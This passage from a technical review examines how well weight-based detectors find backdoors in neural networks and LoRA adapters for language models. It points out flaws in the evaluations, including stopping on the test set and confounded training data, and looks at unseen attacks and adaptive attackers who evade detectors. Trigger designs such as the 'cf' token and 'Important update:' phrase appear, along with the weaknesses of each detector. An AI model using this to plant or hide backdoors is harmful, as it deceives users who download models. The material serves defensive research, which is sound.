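| Variational graph autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
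| DeepWalk | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Original masked autoencoder (GraphMAE) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| OCGEC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Principal component analysis, which reduces many numbers to the few combinations that vary most, has no message passing, and it failed completely. This is only weak evidence that the graph is essential, because the combinations that vary most need not be related to backdoors. A weight statistics baseline, using the mean and spread of each layer's weights, would be a better comparison.

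DeepWalk's AUC was at least 0.70 on all three tasks, which is difficult to explain. DeepWalk describes each node by taking random walks along the edges, and its standard form ignores node features. OCGEC's edges have no weights, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the structure is fixed and that backdoor attacks usually don't change it. Clean and backdoored networks should therefore give DeepWalk identical graphs, and its AUC should be about 0.5. Either Jiang and colleagues added the weights to DeepWalk in a way they don't mention, or something other than the backdoor distinguished the two groups.

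OCGEC's AUC stayed almost the same when the researchers varied the length of each filter's vector from 8 to 1,024 numbers, and when they varied the learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Training on more clean networks improved the AUC, though OCGEC already worked with far fewer than 2,048. Since eight numbers per filter are enough to separate backdoored and clean networks in these tests, the difference between them seems to be a coarse property of the weights. It could come from the backdoor or from a general difference in how the researchers trained the networks.

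### Stopping on the test set

OCGEC's encoder keeps changing while the sphere shrinks, so the final detector depends on when training stops. Jiang and colleagues train for at most ten rounds and stop early based on the training objective and the AUC on the test set. They therefore report the detector's score on the same networks they used to help choose it.

By a rough calculation, with 128 networks of each kind and a true AUC of 0.90, chance alone would move the measured AUC by about 0.02. If ten rounds had independent errors of this size, the best of them would average about 0.93. The effect of chance is probably smaller than this, because every round uses the same test networks and so the errors are not independent. But the detector itself may also get better and worse from round to round, in which case choosing the best round could raise the reported AUC more. Jiang and colleagues do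 not report the AUC after each round.

The choice also conflicts with the method's purpose. OCGEC is meant for defenders who have no backdoored networks, but they would need some to calculate an AUC. A real user would have to stop after a fixed number of rounds or rely on the training objective alone, which is a poor guide because a useless encoder can also minimise it.

The paper's first version, from December 2023, lists a validation set of 128 networks for each task, but both that version and the revised one describe using the test set to decide when to stop training. Using the validation set would have been better, although computing an AUC would still require some of its networks to have backdoors.

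The two versions also describe different detectors. In the first, Jiang and colleagues include each filter's bias in its node features, fix the centre of the sphere, and minimise only the distances to the centre and the size of the encoder's weights. In the revised version, they leave out the biases, let the centre move, and also minimise the radius. These changes should alter at least some results, but all the AUCs in the main comparison are identical to the last decimal, so it is unclear which detector produced them.

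### Two per cent of the data against fifty

The largest uncertainty about OCGEC concerns the amount of data used to train the clean and backdoored networks. Jiang and colleagues trained the 2,048 clean networks on 2% of each dataset because a defender normally has little clean data. They trained the backdoored networks on 50% because the attacker has more. The table compares the accuracy of clean networks trained on 2% and on 50%.

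| Task | Trained on 2% | Trained on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 61% |
| Speech | 68% | 83% |
| Film reviews | 71% | 74% |

The backdoored networks are about as accurate as the clean ones trained on 50% of the data. For traffic signs, this means the detector was trained on networks that misclassified more than half of all signs, then tested on backdoored networks that classified almost all of them correctly. A network trained on 25 times as much data is likely to have different weights whether or not it has a backdoor. Since OCGEC flags everything unlike its training networks, it may partly measure how much training a network has had.

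How much this matters depends on the clean test networks. If they also learned from 2% of the data, every test compares poorly trained clean networks with well-trained backdoored ones, and a detector could get a high AUC by measuring only how well each network was trained. If they learned from 50%, the two groups match in how well they were trained, and a high AUC would be evidence that backdoors leave a detectable trace.

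The two versions of the paper do not settle whether the clean test networks, like the backdoored ones, were trained on 50% of the data. The main description says that the clean training networks were made with 2% of the data, then mentions the 128 clean and 128 backdoored test networks together "with a backdoor dataset generated from 50% of the dataset". The 50% could apply to both groups or only to the backdoored one. For the six larger architectures, Jiang and colleagues write that they used 10% of the data for clean networks and 50% for backdoored ones, with no exception for the clean test networks. This favours a difference between the two groups. However, the accuracy figures show that some clean networks were trained on 50%, and testing is the natural use for them. The first version of the paper has the same ambiguous wording, but it also gives an address for the code, which the revised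 version omits.

OCGEC's AUC varies by attack, from 0.88 to nearly 1 on traffic signs and from 0.86 to 1 on CIFAR-10, a wider spread than chance would normally produce with 256 networks. If OCGEC measured only the amount of training, its AUC should be about the same for every attack on a given task, because all the backdoored networks learned from the same share of the data. The kind of attack therefore seems to affect the weights in a way that OCGEC can detect. The amount of training could still contribute a lot to the results. For example, the difference in data could account for an AUC of 0.85, and the traces of particular attacks for the rest.

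The size of the accuracy gap is less informative. The gap is about 53 percentage points on traffic signs and 4 on film reviews, but the average AUC is 0.96 on both. However, accuracy is a poor measure of how far the weights have moved, because training on additional film reviews can keep changing a network's weights without much improving its accuracy.

The ambiguity affects practical use under either reading. People download networks because others have trained them on more data than they have, so almost every clean network a user wants to check will be better trained than the small networks that define OCGEC's sphere. If better training moves a network outside the sphere, the detector will raise false alarms about the networks that are worth downloading. If the AUC is computed from the distances, a high value would not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on where the boundary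 lies. Running OCGEC on clean networks trained on 50% of the data and reporting how many it flags would test this directly.

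## Matched pairs of clean and backdoored networks

The results for DeBUGCN and OCGEC are hard to interpret because their clean and backdoored networks may differ in ways other than the backdoor. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues avoided most of this problem by pairing each backdoored network with a clean one trained the same way on unpoisoned data. On these networks, a graph network that processed every neuron did no better than guessing on two of three attacks, while a detector that used only summaries of each layer's weights was nearly perfect on those two.

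### Training the twins

The researchers trained 1,600 clean ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Each had its own random seed, a peak learning rate drawn at random between 0.001 and 0.1, and a random weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). For each of three attacks, they repeated 200 of these training runs with poisoned data and changed nothing else. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, so the two networks in each pair start out identical and differ after training only because of the poisoned images.

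The BadNets trigger is a white 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the image. The Blended trigger is the same patch at 20% opacity, much smaller than the whole-picture version described earlier. Each WaNet network has its own random warp. Each backdoored network has a random target class and a random share of poisoned images, between 5% and 50%. These networks are more varied than DeBUGCN's collections, but all 200 BadNets networks use the same patch.

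Twins always go into the same split, so a clean network and its backdoored twin are never divided between the detector's training and test sets. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) explains why near-copies are a problem. In an earlier collection, networks that differed only in their random seed had almost the same gap between training and test accuracy. If such networks are in both splits, a predictor can score well by recognising the settings of a network in its training set.

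Each backdoored network trains on as many images as its clean twin, for as long and with the same learning rate, so none of these factors can explain a difference between them. In OCGEC's experiments, the backdoored networks may have trained on more images than the clean ones. The twin design also keeps every class in the training labels, whereas one may have disappeared in DeBUGCN's experiments.

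Poisoning also gives the target class extra examples and leaves fewer clean images to learn from. If a share $\rho$ of the images is poisoned at random, the target class ends up with a share $\rho + 0.1(1-\rho)$ of the ten-class labels, which is 14.5% at the lowest poisoning rate and 55% at the highest, compared with 10% for a clean twin. At the highest rate, only half of the images are still clean. A detector could therefore be responding partly to imbalanced labels or a less well-trained network. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do not report the backdoored networks' clean accuracy or attack success rate, which would help to judge this.

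There is some evidence that imbalanced labels alone do not produce the same trace. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on German traffic signs, where one class has 210 examples and another has 2,250. No class had an unusual average weight in the last layer of the clean networks, but the target class did in the backdoored ones, whether it was the rare class or the common one. However, this comparison covers only four networks and one statistic. A more direct test would be to train another set of clean twins with the same surplus of target-class images and no trigger.

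The detectors don't use the pairing. Most of the 1,600 clean networks have no backdoored twin for a given attack, and the researchers balanced the training set by picking clean networks at random. The matching therefore makes the two groups similar on average. The researchers do not report how often a backdoored network scores higher than its own clean twin, a comparison that would remove the variation in learning rate and weight decay.

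### Results for the three attacks

The flat graph network passes messages between all the neurons of the suspect network. The hierarchical networks do this once and then merge each layer into a single node. One version then uses ordinary message passing between layers, and the other uses a graph transformer. The table gives the mean AUC and standard deviation over three training runs of each detector.

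| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat graph network | 0.977 ± 0.007 | 0.454 ± 0.029 | 0.553 ± 0.053 |
| Weight statistics baseline | 0.986 ± 0.002 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Hierarchical, message passing | 0.896 ± 0.122 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.970 ± 0.028 |
| Hierarchical, graph transformer | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

The plain hierarchical network was unreliable on BadNets. Two runs with an AUC of about 0.97 and one of about 0.75 would give roughly the mean and spread in the table. The version with a graph transformer did not have this problem.

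The weight statistics baseline and the graph transformer version have similar AUCs, but the graph transformer version flagged more of the backdoored networks. It flagged more than 99% of both the BadNets and WaNet networks, while the baseline flagged 78% of the BadNets networks and 89% of the WaNet ones. With an AUC of 0.986, the baseline could have caught more of the BadNets networks at a lower threshold.

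### A recall of 100% and an accuracy of 9%

On Blended, the flat graph network had a recall of 1.000 and an accuracy of 0.092. In all three training runs it labelled every network as backdoored, so its accuracy equals the share of backdoored networks in the test set.

The way the researchers chose the final version of each detector probably explains why it flagged everything rather than nothing. During training they kept the version with the highest F1 score on the validation set. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

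$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a detector's scores contain no information and 9% of the networks are backdoored. However many networks it flags, about 9% of those will be backdoored. F1 therefore depends only on recall, and ranges from 0 when the detector flags nothing to about 0.17 when it flags everything. Choosing by F1 thus favours a useless detector that flags every network.

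The AUC of 0.454 confirms that the scores were uninformative. The proportions suggest that the test set contains backdoored networks from about 24 training runs per attack and clean ones from 240. With these numbers, guessing gives an AUC with a standard error of about 0.06, so both 0.454 and the 0.553 on WaNet are consistent with guessing. The value below 0.5 therefore does not show that the detector had learned to score clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. On WaNet the three runs also flagged very different shares of the networks, with a mean recall of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.39.

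### Where the weight statistics baseline comes from

Unterthiner and colleagues originally designed the baseline to predict how accurately a network classifies images, not to detect backdoors. They described each layer by seven numbers for its weights and seven for its biases: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum, the median and the two quartiles. Their small networks had four layers, so this reduced each network's 4,970 parameters to 56 numbers.

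On networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a predictor based on decision trees explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy when given the 56 statistics, and 97.0% when given all the parameters. The statistics can be computed from the parameters, but Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors could not learn to do this, because finding a quartile requires sorting the weights. A predictor with fewer inputs also needs fewer training examples. Both points could help explain why a graph network given every weight would do worse than a predictor given only a summary of them.

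Fields and colleagues use a simpler statistic to detect backdoors. They average the weights into each output of the last layer and check whether one class has an unusually high average. The target label's average should stand out because, in the training update described earlier, poisoned images from every class push up the weights into that label, while only a label's own images push up the weights into any other label. To measure how far the highest average stands out, they divide its distance from the second highest by its distance from the lowest. For averages of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.030, this gives 0.017 / 0.020, or 0.85.

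With a threshold of 0.38, a test using only this number missed 2% of the TrojAI networks with polygon-shaped triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The test did worse on triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image. Fields and colleagues write that it missed 2% of these networks at a false positive rate of 9%, but their list of results for different thresholds gives 16%. Reese and colleagues add that the normal variation in these averages depends on the architecture and dataset, so a collection of labelled models helps to set the threshold.

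The average weight can also miss a backdoor that shows up elsewhere in the last layer. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the target class of a ResNet-18 with a Blended trigger had an ordinary average weight but the largest bias. Their detector combines several statistics of the last layer's weights and biases, without using a graph. It detected 97.2% of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per network.

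A third approach keeps more detail. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the weights in each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weights) by size and trains a linear classifier on the most informative positions in the sorted lists. This amounts to using very fine quantiles. Sorting keeps every value but discards which neurons it connects, so the result does not depend on the order of the neurons. Sorting helped greatly with networks trained from random starting weights, like the twins, and slightly hurt with networks fine-tuned from a common source. Very coarse summaries worked less well. Using one measure of overall size per tensor gave only 64% accuracy on a set of TrojAI image classifiers.

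### Why the flat graph network failed

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics are less prone to overfitting when there are few networks to learn from. The balanced training set for one attack probably contains backdoored networks from about 140 training runs and a similar number of clean networks. Each graph has 1.4 million edges, so a flexible detector could easily overfit to accidental differences between the clean and backdoored networks.

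The same paper's experiments on predicting accuracy give this explanation mixed support. With only 560 training networks, the flat network had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.85 for a hierarchical network. With all 5,600, both reached 0.90, so the flat network does suffer more from a lack of data. But even with 560 networks it beat the weight statistics baseline, which reached 0.68. In predicting how well a network copes with corrupted images, the baseline did better on the small training set, with 0.85 against 0.81. Which method needs less data therefore seems to depend on the property being predicted.

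Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' other explanation is that the flat network has too few message-passing layers to connect distant parts of a ResNet-18. This limit clearly mattered when they predicted the accuracy of small vision transformers, where memory allowed deeper flat networks. Going from two to eight layers raised the rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.92, matching the hierarchical network. They could not run the same test on the ResNet-18s.

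Another result suggests that reach is not the whole problem. The researchers also trained each detector to sort networks into four groups: clean, BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The flat network had an AUC of 0.959 and an accuracy of 89%. If the groups have the same proportions as in the separate tests, about 77% of these networks are clean and about 8% have each attack. Classifying only the clean and BadNets networks correctly would therefore give an accuracy of about 85%. To reach 89%, the flat network must have classified at least 30% or so of the Blended and WaNet networks correctly, although it could not detect either kind at all when trained on each attack separately.

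The detector could thus pick up some of the signal, and its failure on the separate tests looks at least partly like a failure of training. The four-way task probably provides about twice as many training networks, and the easily detected BadNets networks may help the detector learn useful features early. Accuracy on the training networks would help distinguish overfitting from a failure to learn anything, but the paper does not report it.

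The signal may also be easier to find in whole layers than in individual neurons. The baseline keeps each layer's statistics separate, whereas the flat network merges all 10,125 nodes at the end, so a change in the biases of the ten outputs affects only 0.1% of the merged nodes. This would fit the results across attacks, in which the baseline did best on Blended and worst on BadNets, while the flat network did the opposite. Perhaps recognising an opaque white patch takes only a few filters and so leaves a local trace, while recognising a faint patch or a warp requires small changes to many weights. This is a guess that nobody has tested on the matched pairs.

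Lim and colleagues prove that a graph network can compute layer statistics itself, but their proof relies on an extra feature shared by the whole graph. They leave this feature out of their experiments, and the flat network in the backdoor tests also lacks it, so the proof is little help here.

### Whether the graph helps

The flat network receives all the connections between neurons along with the weights. Of the tests on the twins, this is the most direct check of whether those connections help. The flat network was slightly worse than the baseline on BadNets and useless on the other two attacks.

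Earlier results on a different task, predicting a network's accuracy, were more favourable to graphs. When Kofinas and colleagues tested networks with one fixed architecture, their graph network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.931, compared with 0.915 for weight statistics. The gap was wider on a collection with many different architectures, at 0.804 compared with 0.719. Graph structure varies between networks in that second collection, so the structure itself provides information. The twins are all ResNet-18s, so their graphs have the same structure and differ only in their numerical values.

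Kalogeropoulos and colleagues argue that the hierarchy restores the advantage of graphs, and their best detector beats the baseline on BadNets and WaNet. The hierarchy alone isn't enough, however, because the version with ordinary message passing was behind the baseline on both. The graph transformer alone isn't enough either. When the researchers applied one to the full graph of neurons, it had AUCs of 0.978 on BadNets, 0.430 on Blended and 0.578 on WaNet, much like the flat network. On Blended, it flagged about a tenth of the clean networks and none of the backdoored ones. The comparison is not entirely even, because this was a single run without the random-walk features that help the hierarchical version relate distant layers.

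The advantage might therefore come mostly from relating layers to one another, with little contribution from the graph of neurons. Removing the single round of message passing between neurons, so that the hierarchical network starts from merged layers, could settle this. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did this for accuracy prediction, and performance barely changed. With 10% of the training data, the rank correlation was 0.850 with the neuron-level step and 0.851 without it. They did not repeat the experiment for backdoors. If the result were the same there, backdoor detection would need only the small graph of layers.

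### How far the results extend

All the paired networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same dataset, and the detector is tested only on attacks it was trained on. The paper also tests its methods on unfamiliar architectures and pretrained networks, but only for predicting accuracy.

The collection has fewer independent cases than networks, because it includes five saved versions of each clean network, from epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the backdoored twins follow the same schedule. Versions from one training run resemble each other, so five correct verdicts on them are much weaker evidence than five on unrelated networks. Even if a detector caught the backdoored networks from all 24 test runs, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. The standard deviations in the table do not include this uncertainty, because they measure only how much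 the results change when the researchers retrain the detector and test it on the same networks.

The poisoning rates are also high. Even the lowest, 5%, is 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images to implant a backdoor. Fields and colleagues found that their signal grew with the share of poisoned data (the correlation was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for photo filters), so an attacker who poisons much less of the data may leave a fainter trace. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do not report results by poisoning rate.

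## Tests on unfamiliar attacks, architectures and conditions

A random split of a model collection measures how well a detector judges networks made in the same way as the ones it learned from. Someone who downloads a network usually doesn't know how its maker trained it or what an attacker might have done to it. Four kinds of test come closer to that situation:

- **An unseen attack.** The suspect network has a kind of trigger, or a rule for changing labels, that was absent from the detector's training collection.
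- **An unseen architecture.** The detector has learned from ResNets, for example, and has to judge a DenseNet.
- **An unseen task or starting point.** The suspect network does a different job, or someone fine-tuned it from a pretrained network that is new to the detector.
- **An attacker who knows the detector** and designs the backdoor to escape it.

Published tests of graph-based detectors cover little of this.

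| Detector | Unseen attack | Unseen architecture | Unseen task or starting point | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBUGCN | No | No | No | No |
| OCGEC | Partly | No | No | Two attacks |
| Hierarchical metanetworks | No | Only for predicting accuracy | Only for predicting accuracy | No |

Vartak and colleagues pooled ResNet-50s and DenseNet-121s from the TrojAI programme in one test of DeBUGCN, but the training set presumably included both architectures. Training on one and testing on the other would have tested DeBUGCN on an unseen architecture.

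OCGEC is trained only on clean networks, so every attack is new to it. Its AUCs of 0.86 to 1 are the best evidence that a graph-based detector can recognise unfamiliar backdoors. The test is only partial, because Jiang and colleagues used the AUC on the test networks to decide when to stop training, and the backdoored networks may have been trained on more data than the clean ones. The researchers also trained a new detector for each dataset and, it seems, for each architecture.

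Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attacks. They could run a harder test with the networks they already have by training a detector on the BadNets and Blended networks and testing it on the WaNet ones.

### Predicting the accuracy of unfamiliar networks

The closest evidence on how graph networks handle new architectures comes from a different task, predicting a trained network's accuracy. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues fine-tuned 1,015 vision transformers of many widths and depths, with 2 to 86 million parameters. They trained the metanetworks on 53 architectures with at most 48.4 million parameters, and tested them on six new architectures within that range and nine larger ones.

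They measured performance with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. If there are no ties, a predictor orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of networks correctly, so a $\tau$ of 0 is no better than guessing. The numbers in brackets are $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Predictor | New architectures of familiar size | Larger, up to 1.5 times the training maximum | All larger architectures |
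|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics baseline | 0.795 (0.554) | 0.481 (−0.481) | 0.445 (−1.112) |
| Flat graph network | 0.577 (0.491) | 0.223 (−1.286) | 0.079 (−2.444) |
| Hierarchical network | 0.849 (0.941) | 0.324 (0.497) | 0.207 (0.046) |

On new architectures of familiar size, the hierarchical network ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. On larger architectures, this fell to 60%, compared with 72% for the baseline. The hierarchical network's predicted accuracies for the largest networks were too low but had about the right spread, while the baseline's predictions were too spread out.

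A backdoor detector can keep a high AUC on a new architecture and still flag nearly every clean network. This can happen if all its scores shift, because the threshold has to be set in advance.

The larger networks were also much more accurate than the training networks, with a mean of 83% compared with 55%, so the predictors had to extrapolate to higher accuracies as well as larger networks. A backdoor detector would not have to predict values outside its training range, because it has only two possible outputs. However, the researchers cut all the architectures, old and new, from the same eight pretrained transformers, so the change was smaller than moving from a ResNet to a DenseNet.

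A second experiment tested the methods on networks fine-tuned from an unseen pretrained network. The researchers fine-tuned 728 vision transformers of one architecture from five pretrained networks, then excluded from training all 124 that came from one of the five. The hierarchical network had a rank correlation of 0.885 on test networks from the other four, but only 0.203 on the excluded group, with an $R^2$ of −0.109. On the excluded group, the flat graph network had a rank correlation of 0.109, and the baseline had 0.003, about the same as guessing.

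Part of the good result on familiar starting points came from recognising the starting point. The baseline's rank correlation was 0.855 across all four groups together but averaged only 0.600 within a group. In one group it was −0.092, slightly worse than guessing, while the hierarchical network's was 0.777. A backdoor detector could similarly rely on recognising a network's source if backdoors were more common among networks from one source than from another.

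These experiments show that a graph network can do very well on a random split but lose most of its ability when the starting point changes. They don't establish how well backdoor detection would transfer, because a backdoor's traces might be more or less similar across networks than the signs of accuracy are.

### A perfect score on two triggers

Researchers have tested weight-based detectors without graphs more widely, mostly on adapters for large language models. To adapt such a model cheaply, people often freeze its weights and train a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on changes a weight matrix by

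$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. This number, the rank, is often around 16, whereas the full matrix may have thousands of rows and columns. People share these adapters in public repositories, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in one.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors in the singular values of $\Delta W$, which measure how strongly the weight change acts in each of its independent directions. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions because it is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. For example, the largest singular value makes up 75% of the total when the values are 6, 1 and 1, but 37.5% when they are 3, 3 and 2.

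The detector computes five statistics, including this share, for each of four matrices in one layer. A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers, using learned weights, to classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each, and it made no errors in these tests.

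As in a random split, the test adapters resembled the training adapters. Each backdoored adapter had one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and both triggers appeared in the training and test sets. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. Each language model also had its own detector. With only 50 backdoored adapters per model, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6% at the 95% confidence level.

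Other measurements by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that a single detector would not transfer easily between models. The most useful statistic was different for each of the three models. Across 2,104 adapters, the language model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. They conclude that a backdoor shifts the statistics in a way that depends on the model, and that backdoored adapters do not form one universal cluster. The layer also mattered, since their combined measure of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9.

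### From known attacks to new ones

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested unseen attacks directly in *Z-PEFT*. Their detector also uses singular values but keeps much more detail. A language model's attention layers have many parallel units called heads. For each head, Z-PEFT computes 48 statistics: 16 for the change to the query weight matrix, 16 for the change to the value weight matrix, and 16 for the sum of the two changes. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression turns them into a score.

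The researchers used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. In the first experiment, all the adapters classified news articles, and the backdoors came from four attacks. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence to the text, RIPPLE adds rare words, Syntactic changes the sentence structure, and StyleBkd changes the writing style. The table gives Z-PEFT's AUC after training on one attack and testing on each of the four.

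| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLE | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| RIPPLE | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The detector was almost perfect every time on the attack it was trained on. Its AUC on other attacks averaged 0.87, ranging from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. A detector trained on StyleBkd did well on Syntactic, but one trained on Syntactic could barely recognise RIPPLE.

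PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that reads the full weight changes with a convolutional network, had an AUC of at least 0.996 on known attacks and averaged 0.82 on new ones. The two detectors were almost equal on known attacks, so a comparison on a random split would not have shown the clear difference between them on new ones.

Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth raised Z-PEFT's average to 0.94. This is about the same as picking the best single training attack for each test, but a defender could not know which one to pick. However, when Pitzalis and colleagues trained one detector on a broad mix of datasets, attacks and adapter types, its AUC was only 0.635 on a held-out attack called Alpaca, compared with 1.000 when the training set included it.

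More varied training data could make detection worse. On rank-256 adapters with an attack called Hard, a detector trained only on other ranks of the same attack had an AUC of 0.9999, compared with 0.887 for the detector trained on the broad mix.

Changing the adapter method gave the most extreme result. Z-PEFT transferred almost perfectly to three unseen close variants of LoRA, but its AUC was only 0.26 on AdaLoRA, which divides the rank unevenly between matrices. The detector usually scored backdoored AdaLoRA adapters lower than clean ones, so reversing its scores would have made it more accurate, but a user would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover this.

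The study also includes an apparently earlier, five-statistic version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and reports an average AUC of 0.48 on unseen attacks. The detector also failed on attacks it had been trained on, with AUCs of 0.45 for RIPPLE and 0.41 for Syntactic, so this result does not show that the method transfers badly. The later version with 20 statistics might do better, but it needs four matrices per layer and PADBench contains only two.

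### Graph-based detectors and language models

No graph-based backdoor detector appears to have been tested on a language model or its adapters. OCGEC's test on film reviews comes closest, but the suspect networks were small convolutional classifiers.

The size of the suspect network is one obstacle. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues describe one earlier graph metanetwork that processed language models, for a purpose unrelated to backdoors. The largest of these models had about 111 million parameters, and the metanetwork could handle it only by using 5% of its edges. The most memory-efficient version of their own metanetwork needs 13.2 GB for a training step on a vision transformer with 21.7 million parameters. Memory use grows in proportion to the size of the suspect network, so by rough extrapolation a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 4,000 GB.

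Adapters are much smaller. A rank-16 adapter for two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has

$$32 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \approx 8.4 \text{ million}$$

weights. A graph with one edge for each would be less than half the size of the graphs that hierarchical metanetworks already process for vision transformers, with 19.8 million edges.

An adapter graph would raise a new problem, however. The order of neurons in an ordinary hidden layer is arbitrary, and graph networks are built to ignore it. In an adapter there is no activation function between $A$ and $B$, so much more is arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $G$,

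$$(BG^{-1})(GA) = BA.$$

Two adapters can therefore have different weights in $A$ and $B$ and make the same change to the model. Permutation invariance covers only the cases where $G$ reorders the rows of $A$. The singular values of $\Delta W$ are the same for every $G$, which gives Z-PEFT an advantage over a standard graph network. Other researchers have designed metanetwork layers that account for this larger symmetry in LoRA weights, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have not tested their method on symmetries beyond permutations.

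### An output-based detector and a wider set of attacks

Meta Neural Trojan Detection classifies networks by their outputs, but like most graph-based detectors, it is trained on a collection of models. The triggers in its collection are deliberately varied. In the original tests, the detector's average AUC was 0.97.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection did much worse in a later comparison. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of five image datasets and eight attacks to test its own detector, TRODO. Each dataset has 160 clean networks and 160 backdoored ones, 20 per attack, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Meta Neural Trojan Detection averaged 58.1% on ResNet-18s whose backdoors send all triggered images to one label. When the backdoored networks had also gone through adversarial training, which makes a network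 resistant to small deliberate changes in its input, the method's accuracy on the five datasets was between 49% and 56%.

In a second set of networks, the trigger changes each label to a different one. The average score was 23.8%, which is hard to interpret. A detector that always answered "clean" would be right half the time, while one that scores 23.8% must misclassify most of the clean networks and most of the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse scored similarly, at 23.1%. Either these backdoors reverse the signals that both methods rely on, or something in the comparison lowered the scores. The 58.1% score is more believable, but it does not isolate the effect of unseen attacks, because ResNet-18s are also larger than the networks in the original tests.

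Mirzaei and colleagues report average accuracies of 90.7% and 87.5% for TRODO on the two sets. TRODO makes small changes to images unlike a network's training data and measures how much the network's confidence rises. It does not learn from backdoored networks. Even so, it reached only 61.3% on a later set of test networks from the TrojAI programme, compared with 77% to 86% on five earlier sets.

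Narrow testing is common in the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and ResNets were the most common architecture. The experiment on matched pairs of networks closely fits this pattern.

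Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. NAD, a defence that tries to remove backdoors, had some of the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Only one defence worked well on ImageNet with all four architectures. Many of these defences repair networks or filter data, so the results are limited evidence about graph-based detectors, but they are a reason to doubt that good results on small images will hold for larger ones.

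### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers may know about a detector, especially if its code is public. Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of the defences they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, one who takes the defence into account.

OCGEC is the only graph-based detector that has been tested against adaptive attacks. Jiang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector and tried two such attacks. The table compares the AUCs with those for the ordinary patch attack.

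| Task | Ordinary patch | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.934 | 0.834 | 0.858 |
| Speech | 0.945 | 0.754 | 0.889 |
| Film reviews | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.965 |

The average fell from 0.95 to 0.88, so OCGEC kept much of its ability to detect backdoors. But the attacks may have been weak. A successful adaptive attack would be harder to detect than an ordinary patch. On film reviews, the first attack was no harder to detect and the second was easier. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often these backdoors worked. If the backdoored networks were trained on more data than the clean ones, OCGEC could have detected that difference whatever the attacker did to hide the backdoor.

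Vartak and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on DeBUGCN and concede that a strong one would almost always win. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that publishing a detector may help attackers design attacks that evade it. Neither adapter detector has been tested against an adaptive attacker. TRODO has been, and its average accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9% in the worst case.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of network a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights.

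### When backdoored networks are rare

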